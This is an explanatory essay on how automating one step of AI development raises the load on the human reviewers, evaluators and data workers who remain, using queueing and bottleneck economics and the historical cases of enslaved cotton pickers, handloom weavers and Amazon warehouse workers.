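# How AI automation adds pressure to the human steps that remain in building and overseeing AI

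## Why automating one step can overload the next

Automation usually transfers tasks from people to machines one at a time, because some tasks are much easier to hand over than others. As a result, people and machines often work on different steps of the same process for years. When a machine speeds up one step, more work reaches the next. If people still do that next step and their number hasn't grown, they have to work through more or let it pile up. Engineers encountered this problem in process plants and aircraft cockpits, and economists encountered a version of it when studying why some countries are so much poorer than others. It now occurs in the production of artificial intelligence (AI), where machines write a good deal of the code and people still have to approve it.

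That production process has, very roughly, four stages. Someone or something produces an item, such as a piece of code, a labelled training example or a new model. Someone then checks it, someone decides whether to release it, and someone responds when it fails in use.

People still do several jobs in these stages as machines take over the work around them. Data workers label, rate, write or correct the material on which developers train and test AI models. Code reviewers read proposed changes to a program before the changes go in. Evaluators test a finished model for dangerous abilities before its release. Other people supervise AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little human input. Software maintainers sort reports of security flaws, and investigators work out what happened after an incident. Some jobs span more than one stage (a data worker both produces and checks),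 but in all of them other people rely on the worker to notice mistakes.

### Load and degradation

Discussions of these jobs tend to treat two claims as one. The load claim is that automation raises the load on the people who remain, meaning the amount and difficulty of the work that reaches each person per unit of time. Load can rise through more items, harder items, less time for each item or longer hours, and any such rise is called intensification. The degradation claim is that people do the job worse under a heavier load, for instance by missing more errors. Evidence for the load claim is not evidence for the degradation claim. For example, a reviewer who goes from 10 items a day to 15 and still misses the same share of errors has a heavier load but does not do the job worse.

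Even a count of missed errors can mislead. Suppose 1,000 items arrive in a month, 5% of them contain an error, and reviewers catch 90% of the errors. They catch 45 and miss 5. If the volume doubles and nothing else changes, they catch 90 and miss 10, so twice as many errors get through even though the reviewers are just as accurate. If the doubled volume also lowers the catch rate to 70%, they catch 70 and miss 30. The organization may not notice that review has got worse, because the number of errors it knows about has risen from 45 to 70. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on how institutions can cope with large numbers of AI-written submissions, argues more generally that institutions adjust to the errors they catch, although the harm comes from those they miss.

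### How one slow step caps output

Economists often describe production from two inputs that only partly replace each other with this formula:

Y = (aX^r + (1 − a)H^r)^(1/r)

Y is output, X is the machines' input, such as the amount of code written, and H is people's input, such as hours of careful review. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on X. How easily one input can replace the other depends on r, which economists usually convert into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). If the elasticity is near zero, extra code hardly makes up for missing review, while if it is very high, the two are nearly interchangeable.

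Take a = 0.5, r = −3 (an elasticity of 0.25) and X = H = 1, which gives Y = 1. Now let machines double X. Two to the power −3 is 0.125, so the bracket becomes 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5625, and raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.21. Twice the code yields 21% more output. Unlimited code yields only 26% more, because the X term shrinks to nothing and leaves 0.5 to the power −1/3. Other elasticities, with the same a, give very different answers:

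| Elasticity of substitution | Output gain when X doubles | Output gain when X is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | About 0% | About 0% |
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 100% |
| 1 | 41% | No limit |
| 2 | 46% | No limit |

When the elasticity is below one, the human step caps total output no matter how much of the other input there is. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimated the value of 0.25 for AI output and human effort in software, in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. Their model links several such stages, and the gain from automating an early stage shrinks at each later one. If the checked code goes on to a release stage with the same a and r and unchanged human effort, the 21% gain falls to about 9%. One more stage reduces it to 4%. A tool near the end of the chain therefore raises final output more than an equally powerful tool near the start.

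The formula doesn't account for fatigue, though. H stays at 1 whatever happens to X, so the calculation explains why human work can cap output but not how the cap affects the people doing that work. It does show why they will face more pressure. Doubling the human input would have raised output by 21% before automation, but with unlimited X it doubles output, so any manager who works this out will want more from them.

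### The queue in front of the reviewer

By default, the surplus goes into a queue. Suppose one reviewer can handle an average of 10 items a day, and both arrival times and review times vary randomly. The average time from an item's arrival to its completion, in days, is then 1 divided by the difference between daily capacity and average daily arrivals. If arrivals rise from 8 to 9.5 a day, an increase of less than a fifth, that time quadruples from half a day to two days, and the average backlog grows from 4 items to 19. At 10 or more arrivals a day, the expected wait grows without limit.

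Delays build up because work arrives unevenly. A reviewer can't use an empty hour on Tuesday to read something that arrives on Thursday, and a reviewer at 95% utilization (the share of capacity that arriving work takes up) has almost no spare time to catch up after a busy morning. An overloaded team can look fine for a long time because delays grow faster as utilization rises. Going from 80% to 90% adds half a day to the delay, and going from there to 95% adds another full day.

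If the reviewer spends a sixth less time on each item, capacity rises to 12 a day. With 9.5 items arriving each day, the delay falls from two days to 0.4, shorter than it was before the extra work came. A small cut in care therefore shortens the delay by a large amount, and everyone can see the improvement immediately, while anything the reviewer missed may take months to surface.

### Six ways to respond

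An organization whose inflow is nearing its capacity has six responses open to it.

1. It can let the queue grow. Each item still gets full attention, so the quality of the checking can hold up. Delay has its own cost, and for the people who respond to failures it may be the main one, since a security flaw stays open while the report of it waits.
2. It can add staff. This protects quality as long as the newcomers are about as good as the people already there, which depends on who is available and how long they take to train.
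3. It can hurry each item. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners whose promotion cut the hours for each application went on to search less and grant more, and the patents they granted were less often valid. That is close to a direct test of the degradation claim, although a promotion may change more about a job than the clock.
4. It can check fewer items, or check them less deeply. Sampling is reasonable when the reviewer can tell which items are risky. But there is a standing incentive to go further, which Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, set out. When AI does several steps in a row, a person needs to verify only the last output, so each human checkpoint that a firm removes from the middle saves it the cost of a check. In their example a data scientist reads the finished report and never looks at how the AI fetched the data.
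5. It can reroute work to machines, for instance to an automated reviewer. Quality then depends on whether the machine catches what a person would have caught, and in particular on whether it fails in the same places as the machine that produced the item.
6. It can limit the inflow. The preprint server arXiv did this in 2026 when it capped each submitter at two papers a month. A cap protects the reviewers' attention and turns away some good work.

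Delays, hiring and refusals all show up in somebody's schedule or budget, but the effects of hurried and shallow checking stay hidden until something fails. An organization under pressure will therefore probably come to rely on such checking unless it deliberately measures missed errors.

Hiring more reviewers also delays overload for only a limited time if load keeps compounding. Naito defines load as the number of submissions multiplied by the reviewer time each one needs, and asks when it overtakes capacity. With load growing 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers once postpones that moment by 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate to 15% nearly doubles whatever time is left. These results depend on an assumption about capacity, because load never overtakes capacity that compounds at least as fast. Naito presents the whole constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis, so the 2.6 years is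 not a forecast. The difference between a one-off increase in capacity and a change in load's growth rate does seem robust, since it depends only on compounding.

### Harder work with less practice

People can also get worse at a task when automation leaves them less of it to do. The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, which is about process plants and includes examples from flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who may end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for doing them. The operator's main tasks are then to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

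Taking over a process is hard for someone who has mainly been watching it. Physical skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. Operators learn how the plant behaves by acting and seeing the result, and they recall that knowledge less well when they rarely use it. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who steps in during an emergency has not had that preparation. The emergency probably also calls for unusual actions, so the operator needs to be more skilled than average despite being out of practice.

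Watching an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cites laboratory vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer decides faster than a person can and weighs more factors, the person can't check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

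Automation takes away the easy parts of a job, so the load on people who check AI can rise because each item is harder, even if the number of items stays flat or falls. The first generation of overseers may also do well because of skills they built by doing the work by hand, which their successors won't have. Bainbridge raised that worry about plant operators in 1983, and researchers have since looked for a similar loss of skill among doctors who work with AI. Bainbridge's paper recommended practice, either at the controls for part of each shift or on a simulator, and suggested that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training because their operators intervene so rarely. The paper is a short argument based on other people's studies. It gives good reasons to expect degradation but doesn't measure how large it is.

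A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and reviews research on why their overseers let errors through. People go along with a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and they agree more readily if they see it before forming their own view. Users who must approve one agent action after another stop paying close attention to what they approve, a pattern called approval fatigue. People also rely more on rules of thumb when they are mentally overloaded.

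Automation bias makes it harder to tell whether a heavier workload is causing worse reviews, because even a reviewer with plenty of time can approve a wrong answer that is fluent and plausible. If errors rise after a firm brings in AI, the cause might be the extra volume, the loss of practice or misplaced trust. Each calls for a different fix. Adding staff, for example, would help with the volume but wouldn't correct misplaced trust.

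### From O-rings to scarce verification

The economic theory of weak links started with quality. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) is named after the seals whose malfunction destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. In the paper's model, a product needs n tasks. Each worker has a quality q, the average share of the product's maximum value that remains after that worker's task, and expected output is proportional to all the q's multiplied together. Two mediocre workers can't replace one good worker within the same chain.

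Because the qualities of the stages multiply, a decline at one stage can cancel an improvement at another. If all four stages of the AI pipeline have a quality of 0.9, the product keeps 0.9^4, or about 66%, of its potential value. If a machine raises the first stage to 0.99, the figure rises to 72%. If the extra volume then lowers the checking stage from 0.9 to 0.8, the figure falls to 64%, slightly worse than before the automation. The model fits only roughly, since Kremer assumes that workers' mistakes are independent, while the purpose of a check is to catch other people's mistakes. Kremer also considered tasks done in sequence, and found that the most skilled workers should end up at the later stages, where a mistake destroys more of the value already added. By that logic, the people who check and release AI systems should be among the most skilled in the pipeline.

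*Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (Jones, 2011) uses a related idea to help explain the huge income gaps between countries. When inputs complement each other, a problem at one point in a production chain can sharply cut output. Jones later applied this idea to AI with Tonetti in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), which models US growth using tasks with an elasticity of substitution below one, so that total output can't exceed that of the scarcest task. In their historical accounting, most of the productivity gain came from moving more tasks onto fast-improving machines. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth in American private business up to 2023 would not have happened. They find that growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy instead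 automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, but only once the last weak links are gone.

Other economists think bottlenecks limit growth less than this. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, contrasts Jones and Tonetti's model with one by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The disagreement is largely about how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. Neither model includes much about how well people do those tasks in the meantime.

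*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) comes closest to that question because it models human verification as the scarce task. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) In this model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and on experience that takes years to build. As the gap widens, more work becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A firm that deploys such work unchecked keeps the gain and passes much of the risk on to others, so doing this can be rational for the firm even when it is bad for everyone else.

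Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of checkers to shrink, because experts learn by doing routine work as juniors, and that is the work AI automates first. They cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Fewer juniors now could mean fewer experts in some years, but that loss of expertise is still a prediction. They also warn that an AI checker with the same blind spots as the AI it checks will pass that AI's errors and create false confidence. They name some counteracting forces, such as tools that condense an agent's behaviour into signals an expert can read, and simulated practice that trains people faster.

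Weak links are a safety concern as well as an economic one. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they slow the benefits of AI and may speed up its risks, because breaking one link can do great damage when everything else depends on it.

### The case that automation helps the people who remain

There is a good argument, based on the same O-ring model, that this view is too pessimistic. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better, which the paper calls the focus mechanism. Automation also raises the value of the bottleneck tasks that remain, so labour income can rise. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, gives the example of a radiologist who no longer does routine triage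 (sorting cases by urgency) and has more time for difficult diagnoses. Better and cheaper service may then attract more customers and create more jobs.

The scarcity of reviewers should also help. If an extra reviewer now doubles output where one used to add a fifth, firms have good reason to pay reviewers more, hire more of them and build them better tools. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, likewise find that productivity is especially sensitive to thinly staffed tasks, which makes those tasks an obvious place to invest. AI can also reduce the work of checking directly, by making fewer errors or by pointing reviewers to the risky parts. Even Bainbridge reports a study in which people controlled a single simple loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator, which suggests that machines help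 most when the workload is high.

How much the focus mechanism protects quality depends on the number of items to check. A developer who spends five hours a day writing 10 items and three hours checking them has 18 minutes to check each one. If AI does all the writing and the number of items stays at 10, the developer can spend all eight hours checking, or 48 minutes per item. The time per item falls below the original 18 minutes only if the number of items exceeds two and two-thirds times the original. Gans accepts that automation can leave checkers with either more or less time per item, and notes that AI sometimes intensifies work or lengthens the working day.

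The example also assumes that the person who saves time is the one who does the checking. This is true of developers who review the output of their own AI tools, but much less so later in the pipeline, where producing and checking are often separate jobs, sometimes in separate organizations. When AI helps someone outside a software project find security flaws faster, it doesn't save time for the maintainer who has to check the reports.

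A shortage of reviewers leads to higher pay and more hiring if whoever benefits from the checking also pays for it. This is likely inside a firm that bears the losses from its own failures. A firm that can pass those losses on to others, as in Catalini and colleagues' model, has less reason to hire. Even when the money is available, new reviewers take time to train, while the queue starts growing as soon as work arrives faster than existing reviewers can check it.

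## Cotton pickers and handloom weavers after the first textile machines

Making cotton cloth in the late eighteenth century took five main steps: growing the plant, picking the cotton, removing the seeds, spinning the fibre into yarn and weaving the yarn. Inventors mechanized seed removal and spinning first. British factory owners adopted spinning machines from the 1770s, and in 1793 the American inventor Eli Whitney introduced a gin, a machine for removing seeds, that worked on the kind of cotton most of the American South could grow. Picking and weaving stayed manual for decades longer. Enslaved people did most of the picking in the South, and free weavers in Britain, usually working at home, did the weaving. Both steps became bottlenecks, which benefited the weavers for about twenty years but never benefited the pickers.

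The machines put pressure on the two groups in different ways. Spinning comes before weaving, so cheap yarn piled up in front of the weavers, roughly as AI-written code piles up in front of a reviewer. The pickers had no such backlog, since picking comes before ginning. The pressure on them came from demand, because mills wanted far more raw cotton than before and slaveholders stood to get rich by supplying it.

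### Picking after the gin

Upland cotton, which grew away from the coast, had fuzzy seeds that clung to the fibre, and Whitney's gin could remove them with little labour. An older machine could already remove the smooth seeds of Sea Island cotton, a finer type grown on the coasts of South Carolina, Georgia and Florida. Nearly all the other work needed to produce a bale was still manual. In *Toward a Political Economy of Slave Labor*, the historian Edward Baptist (2016) identifies growing and harvesting the cotton as two bottlenecks that remained after the gin.

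Harvesting limited cotton production more than planting and tending did. Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode (2008), in *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*, estimate that in the early years one person could pick only about half the acreage they could plant and tend. Picking took dexterity and long hours of stooping more than strength, so planters also sent children and old people into the fields.

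*Productivity Growth and the Regional Dynamics of Antebellum Southern Development* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2010) estimates that cotton output still grew sixtyfold between 1800 and 1860. Olmstead and Rhode's earlier paper gives a growth rate of 6.6% a year, which compounds to a little under fiftyfold. Roughly 4.2 points of that annual growth came from a larger enslaved farm workforce in the counties that grew cotton commercially, and the other 2.4 points came from higher output per worker. Over sixty years, that comes to about twelve times as many workers and about four times as much cotton per worker. The enslaved population of the whole country grew more slowly than the workforce in those counties, at 2.4% a year from 1804, or nearly fourfold by 1860.

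Slaveholders brought about the twelvefold increase by force. Baptist estimates that they moved a million people to the new cotton territory in the seventy years before the Civil War. One of them, Charles Ball, was saving to buy his freedom in Maryland when a slave trader marched him 500 miles in irons to a South Carolina cotton plantation in 1805. Planters also took enslaved people out of towns and industry. Of the six responses open to an organization with too much work, planters relied mainly on adding people and driving each of them harder, because enslaved people could neither refuse nor quit.

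They enforced the second response with scales and whips. On many plantations an overseer weighed each person's cotton at the end of the day and wrote the figure in a book. Printers were selling ready-ruled books for these records by the 1810s. J. W. Monett, a Mississippi doctor writing in the 1830s, described how the overseer then called out anyone who had brought in less than usual and, if the excuse didn't satisfy him, gave them ten, twenty or fifty strokes. Some people ran away rather than face punishment for picking too little cotton or bringing it in dirty.

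### Why each person picked more

Those record books are the main evidence on picking rates. Olmstead and Rhode collected 704,800 daily entries for about 6,200 people on 142 plantations. Their trend line for Upland cotton rises from 28 pounds per person per day in 1801 to 114 pounds in 1862. The rate still more than triples after they adjust for the size and sex of the workforce, the season and the region. The dispute that followed is about what caused the rise, and nobody in it seriously contests that picking rates rose.

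Olmstead and Rhode attribute the faster picking to new cotton varieties. In 1806 a Mississippi planter, Walter Burling, brought back seed from Mexico City, and over the next two decades breeders crossed it with local types. The new plants had larger bolls, and more of them ripened at once. Their cotton hung out of the pod, which made it easier to pick than the early varieties, whose fibre stuck to the pod. Usable fibre also rose from a quarter or less of the picked weight to roughly a third with the best new types.

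They argue largely by ruling out other causes. Plantations with larger crews had higher picking rates, but the effect disappears when they compare each plantation only with itself over time, which suggests that larger work gangs didn't make picking more efficient. Picking was also individual work. Rates barely moved on Sea Island plantations, where breeders had produced nothing comparable, though they should have risen there too if planters had become better at driving people. Better western land explains part of the gain, but rates grew 1.5% a year even in the older eastern states, compared with 2.1% in the newer ones.

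The most telling comparisons come from small samples on single plantations. On one Louisiana plantation in 1847, the same 58 people picked a new variety called Mastodon on four days and other cotton on the remaining 82. They picked 32% more per day on the Mastodon days, after adjustment for the time of season. On another plantation, pickers averaged 74 pounds a day in October in the 1810s, before the Mexican seed arrived. In October 1866, twenty freed men and women there averaged 157 pounds a day over two days. Two days is very little data, but the rate was about twice as high even though slavery had ended.

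Baptist starts from the same figures. His book *The Half Has Never Been Told* (2014) argues, in a passage reprinted in *What Historians Missed about the Baptist Kerfuffle* (2014), that slaveholders used measurement "to calibrate torture". Each picker had to bring in a minimum weight. Those who fell short faced the whip, and those who exceeded their quota got a higher one, so pickers had to keep finding faster ways to work and the slaveholders kept the gain. Baptist relies mainly on the testimony of survivors of slavery. Ball, for example, described an overseer who made the fastest man set the pace for the whole field, and a working day without the customary breaks and meals. In a comment on *Continuing the Debate on Slavery and Capitalism* (2015), a post on the early American history blog The Junto, Baptist adds that planters adopted a new labour system around 1800 and that the existence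 of systematic picking records supports this.

Olmstead replied to Baptist in one of the reviews that Murray (2015) collected in *Roundtable of Reviews for The Half Has Never Been Told*. One person's picking could vary by 30% or more from one day to the next, and rates fell at the end of each season, so planters would have had to lower quotas regularly as well as raise them. Baptist reproduced the rising chart for Upland cotton but left out the flat one for Sea Island cotton beside it. Output per person hardly rose in rice and tobacco either, although planters of those crops also had whips. Baptist's own account of plantations around 1800 is already horrific, which makes it hard to believe that owners were then getting only a quarter of what people could physically do.

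The economic historian Bradley Hansen, quoted by the pseudonymous blogger Pseudoerasmus (2015) in *The Baptist Question Redux*, distinguishes two ways picking rates can rise. Planters can force people closer to their physical limit, or plants that are easier to pick can raise the limit itself. Olmstead and Rhode assume that coercion was brutal throughout the period, but they disagree with Baptist about whether its effectiveness increased enough to explain a fourfold rise in picking rates.

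Baptist has a good answer to the Sea Island comparison. Baptist (2015), in *Correcting an Incorrect "Corrective"*, argues that Sea Island and Upland plantations differed in how they organized labour as well as in their seeds, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. Planters on the coast used the task system, under which a person who finished a fixed daily amount could stop, and long-established communities resisted any increase in that amount. Baptist accepts that seeds were probably part of the explanation. Commenters responded that rates for Upland cotton rose in the older states too. This doesn't settle the matter, because Baptist places Upland cotton in general under the dawn-to-dusk system, and Ball's plantation was itself in one of the older states, South Carolina.

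The Sea Island evidence is probably weaker than Olmstead and Rhode made it sound, especially as it covers only 35 plantation-years, but their case doesn't depend on it. The Mastodon comparison holds the people, the overseers and the season constant, and Baptist has no evidence as direct on the other side. The sociologist John Clegg objected that Baptist's book offers no direct evidence that planters passed on improved methods of coercion or that pickers passed on faster techniques. Ball's description of pace-setting comes from a day of hoeing, when people moved down the rows together, which they didn't do when picking. Coercion without new plants also has a poor record of raising output per person. Pseudoerasmus (2014), in *Baptism by Blood Cotton*, points to Caribbean sugar before 1800, where a very harsh gang system produced little or no growth.

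Later pickers reached similar rates without slavery. Government bulletins of the 1930s most often gave 125 pounds for a ten-hour day, and the economist Trevon Logan found that children on his family's farm in Mississippi picked about 120 pounds a day in their late teens, between 1952 and 1965. These pickers may have had better plants than pickers had in 1860, and Logan's figures come from a single family. Still, picking at these rates doesn't seem to have required a technique that only torture could extract.

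Baptist has also argued that productivity fell after emancipation, which would suggest that coercion had been keeping it high. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated that output per worker on southern farms fell by 31% to 43% between 1860 and 1880, but his estimates cover all crops, not just cotton, and other specialists dispute that productivity fell. Hansen (2015) points out that a fall would fit Olmstead and Rhode's account equally well, because people can be expected to do less work once no one is forcing them to work at their limit. Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimated that Black labour participation dropped by 28% to 37% once people had a choice, which suggests that their workload under slavery had been very heavy.

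### Did the gin make the work harder?

Whether the gin increased the load on cotton pickers depends on what counts as load. The gin helped make Upland cotton profitable across most of the South, and slaveholders responded by forcing far more people to grow it. This is true whichever side is right about picking rates. The gin wasn't the only cause, though. British spinning machines created much of the demand, and the historian Angela Lakwete has argued that removing seeds was less of an obstacle before Whitney than the usual story suggests.

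It is less clear that each person's work became harder. A picker's load depends on the difficulty of the work as well as the amount, and each pound of cotton became easier to pick. If seeds explain most of the fourfold rise in picking rates, pickers may have been working about as hard in 1860 as in 1800, near their limit in both years. In the newer states, picking rates rose from 42 pounds in 1811 to 111 in 1840 and then grew slowly. That timing fits the spread of Mexican seed far better than the introduction of the gin in 1793.

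Two complications suggest that the work intensified. The records count pounds per day, so longer days could account for some of the rise. Pseudoerasmus calculates that if the picking day had gone from eight hours to twelve, a fourfold rise per day would be only 2.7-fold per hour. Those hours are hypothetical, but Ball's testimony about lost breaks makes some lengthening plausible. Plants that were easier to pick also brought pickers no rest, because once a person could pick more, planters put more land under cotton, and the same people had to plant and weed it.

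The quality of the picking is much harder to assess. Overseers punished people for "trashy" cotton, which had leaves and dirt in it, but the picking books that Olmstead and Rhode analysed record weight. Breeding improved the fibre over the period, so the crop's price or grade is a bad guide to how carefully people picked it. The case therefore gives strong evidence that the workload was coerced, but almost none on whether the quality of the picking fell.

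### The weavers' good years and their collapse

In Britain, the first textile machines automated spinning but not weaving, the last step. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780, and power-assisted versions cut it to 300 by about 1795, according to figures cited in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). The yarn then had to be woven, and almost all weaving was still done by individuals at handlooms, often with help from their families.

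Weavers prospered from about 1780 to 1800. Historians have suggested that a weaver could then earn 40 shillings in a four-day week. Weavers decided when and how hard to work, and people spoke of them as selling cloth rather than labour. So the growing supply of yarn raised the number of weavers and their income without, as far as anyone can tell, overworking them. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, and many newcomers were spinners whose work machines had taken over.

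Acemoglu and Johnson trace the decline with figures that the statistician George Wood compiled in 1910:

| Year | Handloom weavers | Cotton factory workers | Handloom weaver's weekly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 | No figure |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 | 20 shillings |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 | 8 shillings 3 pence |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 | 6 shillings 3 pence (in 1830) |
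| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 | No figure |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 | No figure |

Money earnings can mislead when prices are changing, and economic historians have argued for decades about prices in this period. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Robert Allen's index, which combines rival series by Charles Feinstein and Gregory Clark and gives bread a weight consistent with how much wheat was available. The choice of index makes little difference for the handloom weavers, though it matters for British workers as a whole, whose real wages rose 25% between 1815 and 1851 on Allen's figures and 51% on Clark's. On Allen's index, the weavers' real earnings fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820, to about a quarter of their level in the best years. A parliamentary committee of 1835 found a similar fall in the amount of food a week's earnings could buy. Averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat,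 it fell from 281 pounds around 1800 to 103 pounds around 1820.

Easy entry into the trade probably caused a good deal of the early fall in handloom weavers' earnings. Between 1806 and 1820, weekly earnings fell by 59% while the number of weavers rose by 30%. When anyone can take up a step, workers for it don't stay scarce for long, even if the work keeps coming. Britain had only 14,150 power looms in 1820. Even if each did the work of four handlooms, a generous estimate for that date, they would have handled about a fifth of the weaving. The power loom, the usual explanation for the decline, did eventually destroy the trade, but it became overwhelming only later, with at least 100,000 in use by 1833.

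Weavers seem to have worked more as their pay fell. They were paid by the piece, so when the price dropped they had to weave more to earn the same income. By the 1830s, they were generally thought to work 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. Some of this testimony comes from weavers petitioning Parliament for help, who had reason to exaggerate, but less sympathetic observers confirm the poverty. Near Colne in Lancashire, a family's weekly earnings fell from 52 shillings in 1814 to 12 in 1832. Rent and loom repairs left less than 8 of those 12 shillings for food and everything else.

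The weavers' work intensified, but the increased supply of yarn didn't directly cause this. Weavers could take three days off a week when work was most plentiful relative to their numbers, and they worked longest once their labour had become cheap. Acemoglu and Johnson's evidence covers earnings, prices, hours and employment but not faults in the weaving, so it is unclear whether the longer hours produced worse cloth.

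Hundreds of thousands of weavers stayed in the trade, partly because they had few other jobs to go to. In 1820 cotton factories employed only 126,000 people, most of them spinners, and factory owners often preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. No other industry nearby was growing fast enough to take in 240,000 weavers. The historian David Landes blamed the weavers' obstinacy, saying they wouldn't give up their independence for factory discipline. That explains some of this, since factory workers earned more by 1820.

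### Who gains from being the bottleneck

Gans and Goldfarb's argument that automation raises the value of the tasks left to people holds up surprisingly well here. Both handloom weaving and cotton picking became more valuable. The real price of an enslaved man of prime working age rose 1.9% a year from 1804, nearly tripling by 1860, while the real price of cotton fell slowly. Prices reflected the scarcity of labour, but the gain went to slaveholders. Scarcity gives workers better terms only if they can withhold their work or take it elsewhere, and an enslaved picker who tried either risked whipping or worse.

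Weavers had that freedom in law, and for a while in practice, because merchants competed for them. They lost most of it when their numbers grew without any growth in their alternatives. They also had no right to bargain collectively, and fewer than one man in ten could vote. Contemporaries reported that factory owners quietly agreed not to hire workers who had quit a nearby employer.

Cheap yarn gave the weavers perhaps two good decades before their earnings fell, and machines took over much of the weaving about two decades after that. Observers who generalized from the good years were badly wrong. MIT Stone Center (2026) recounts how David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, at first believed that machines would necessarily benefit workers but changed his mind after seeing what happened to the weavers. Hand picking lasted into the second half of the twentieth century because early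 attempts to build a mechanical harvester failed. Being hard to replace helps workers who can bargain, but the enslaved pickers could not, so their long period as the bottleneck did them no good and mostly gave their enslavers a reason to hold on to them.

The parallel with enslaved cotton pickers applies only to the economics of who captures the value of a scarce step. Slavery was a system of violence and ownership, and an overworked code reviewer is not comparable to an enslaved person. The weavers are a closer match for present-day workers. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What Can the Early Industrial Revolution Teach Us About Technology and Work* argues from their history that workers will need political and bargaining power to get a share of the gains from AI, even where AI makes them more productive. The pay of data workers is one place to look for whether they are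 getting that share.

The comparison is weakest on safety. Cotton could be weighed and cloth measured by the yard. An overseer with a picking book could tell the same evening who had fallen behind, but a count of approvals doesn't show which errors a reviewer missed.

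## Warehouse workers alongside robots

Like the first textile machines, the robots in Amazon's warehouses took over one step of a process and left the next to people. In a traditional warehouse, workers walk along the shelves to find the items in an order. Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva in 2012, and in its robotic warehouses a low robot now slides under a shelf unit, lifts it and carries it to a worker at a fixed station. The worker still has to figure out how to grasp each item, according to 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), a Chinese news article. Amazon had 15,000 robots in 2014, 200,000 in 2019 and more than a million by October 2026.

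Most of these robots only move goods. A few thousand are arms that can pick something up, and Amazon plans to more than double that number in 2026. One of these arms, Vulcan, handles the highest and lowest compartments, which people reach by climbing a ladder or bending down. In early 2025, about 19% of Vulcan's requests went to people because of planning failures, and the arm completed 91% of the 5,157 retrievals it attempted. Together, the planning failures and failed retrievals left people with roughly a quarter of the work meant for Vulcan.

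People at the stations do three main jobs. Stowers put incoming goods into the shelf units, pickers take out the items customers ordered, and packers put those items into boxes or envelopes.

### What walking did for the worker

Walking between shelves is tiring, but it gives the arms, shoulders and back a rest. Suppose a picker needs 10 seconds to find, lift and scan an item and 20 seconds to walk to the next one. That makes 120 items an hour, with 20 minutes of handling and 40 of walking. If robots cut the gap between items to 2 seconds, the picker gets through 300 items an hour and spends 50 minutes handling them. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the load on the arms can more than double even if the picker handles each item no faster.

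Amazon's actual targets are in this range. The Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff under Senator Bernie Sanders, draws on interviews with 135 current and former workers. At robotic sites, some stowers had to put away up to 350 items an hour, and some pickers had to take out up to 450, or one every eight seconds. Other workers reported lower targets, down to 220 an hour for stowing. On one packing machine the target was 600 an hour, or 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour's break.

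Software also discourages workers from taking breaks of their own. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less between scans over a whole shift, and time lost to stretching, machine faults and trips to the toilet counted toward that average. At that rate, a five-minute break puts a worker 23 items behind. Amazon separately tracks the time workers spend inactive. One internal chart in the Senate report shows more disciplinary write-ups for low speed than for any other reason.

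Amazon denies that it has fixed quotas. In its reply to the report, it says its "performance expectations" are based on what the team at each site is achieving in a given week, so most people meet them. A target set this way adjusts to what people can do, but it also rises whenever most of the team speeds up.

### Fewer severe injuries, more minor ones

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025), the main study of how warehouse robots affect workers, compared Amazon's robotic warehouses with its traditional ones and found fewer serious injuries but more minor ones in the robotic warehouses. The data covered more than 140 US warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*, an unsigned summary of the 2023 working paper.

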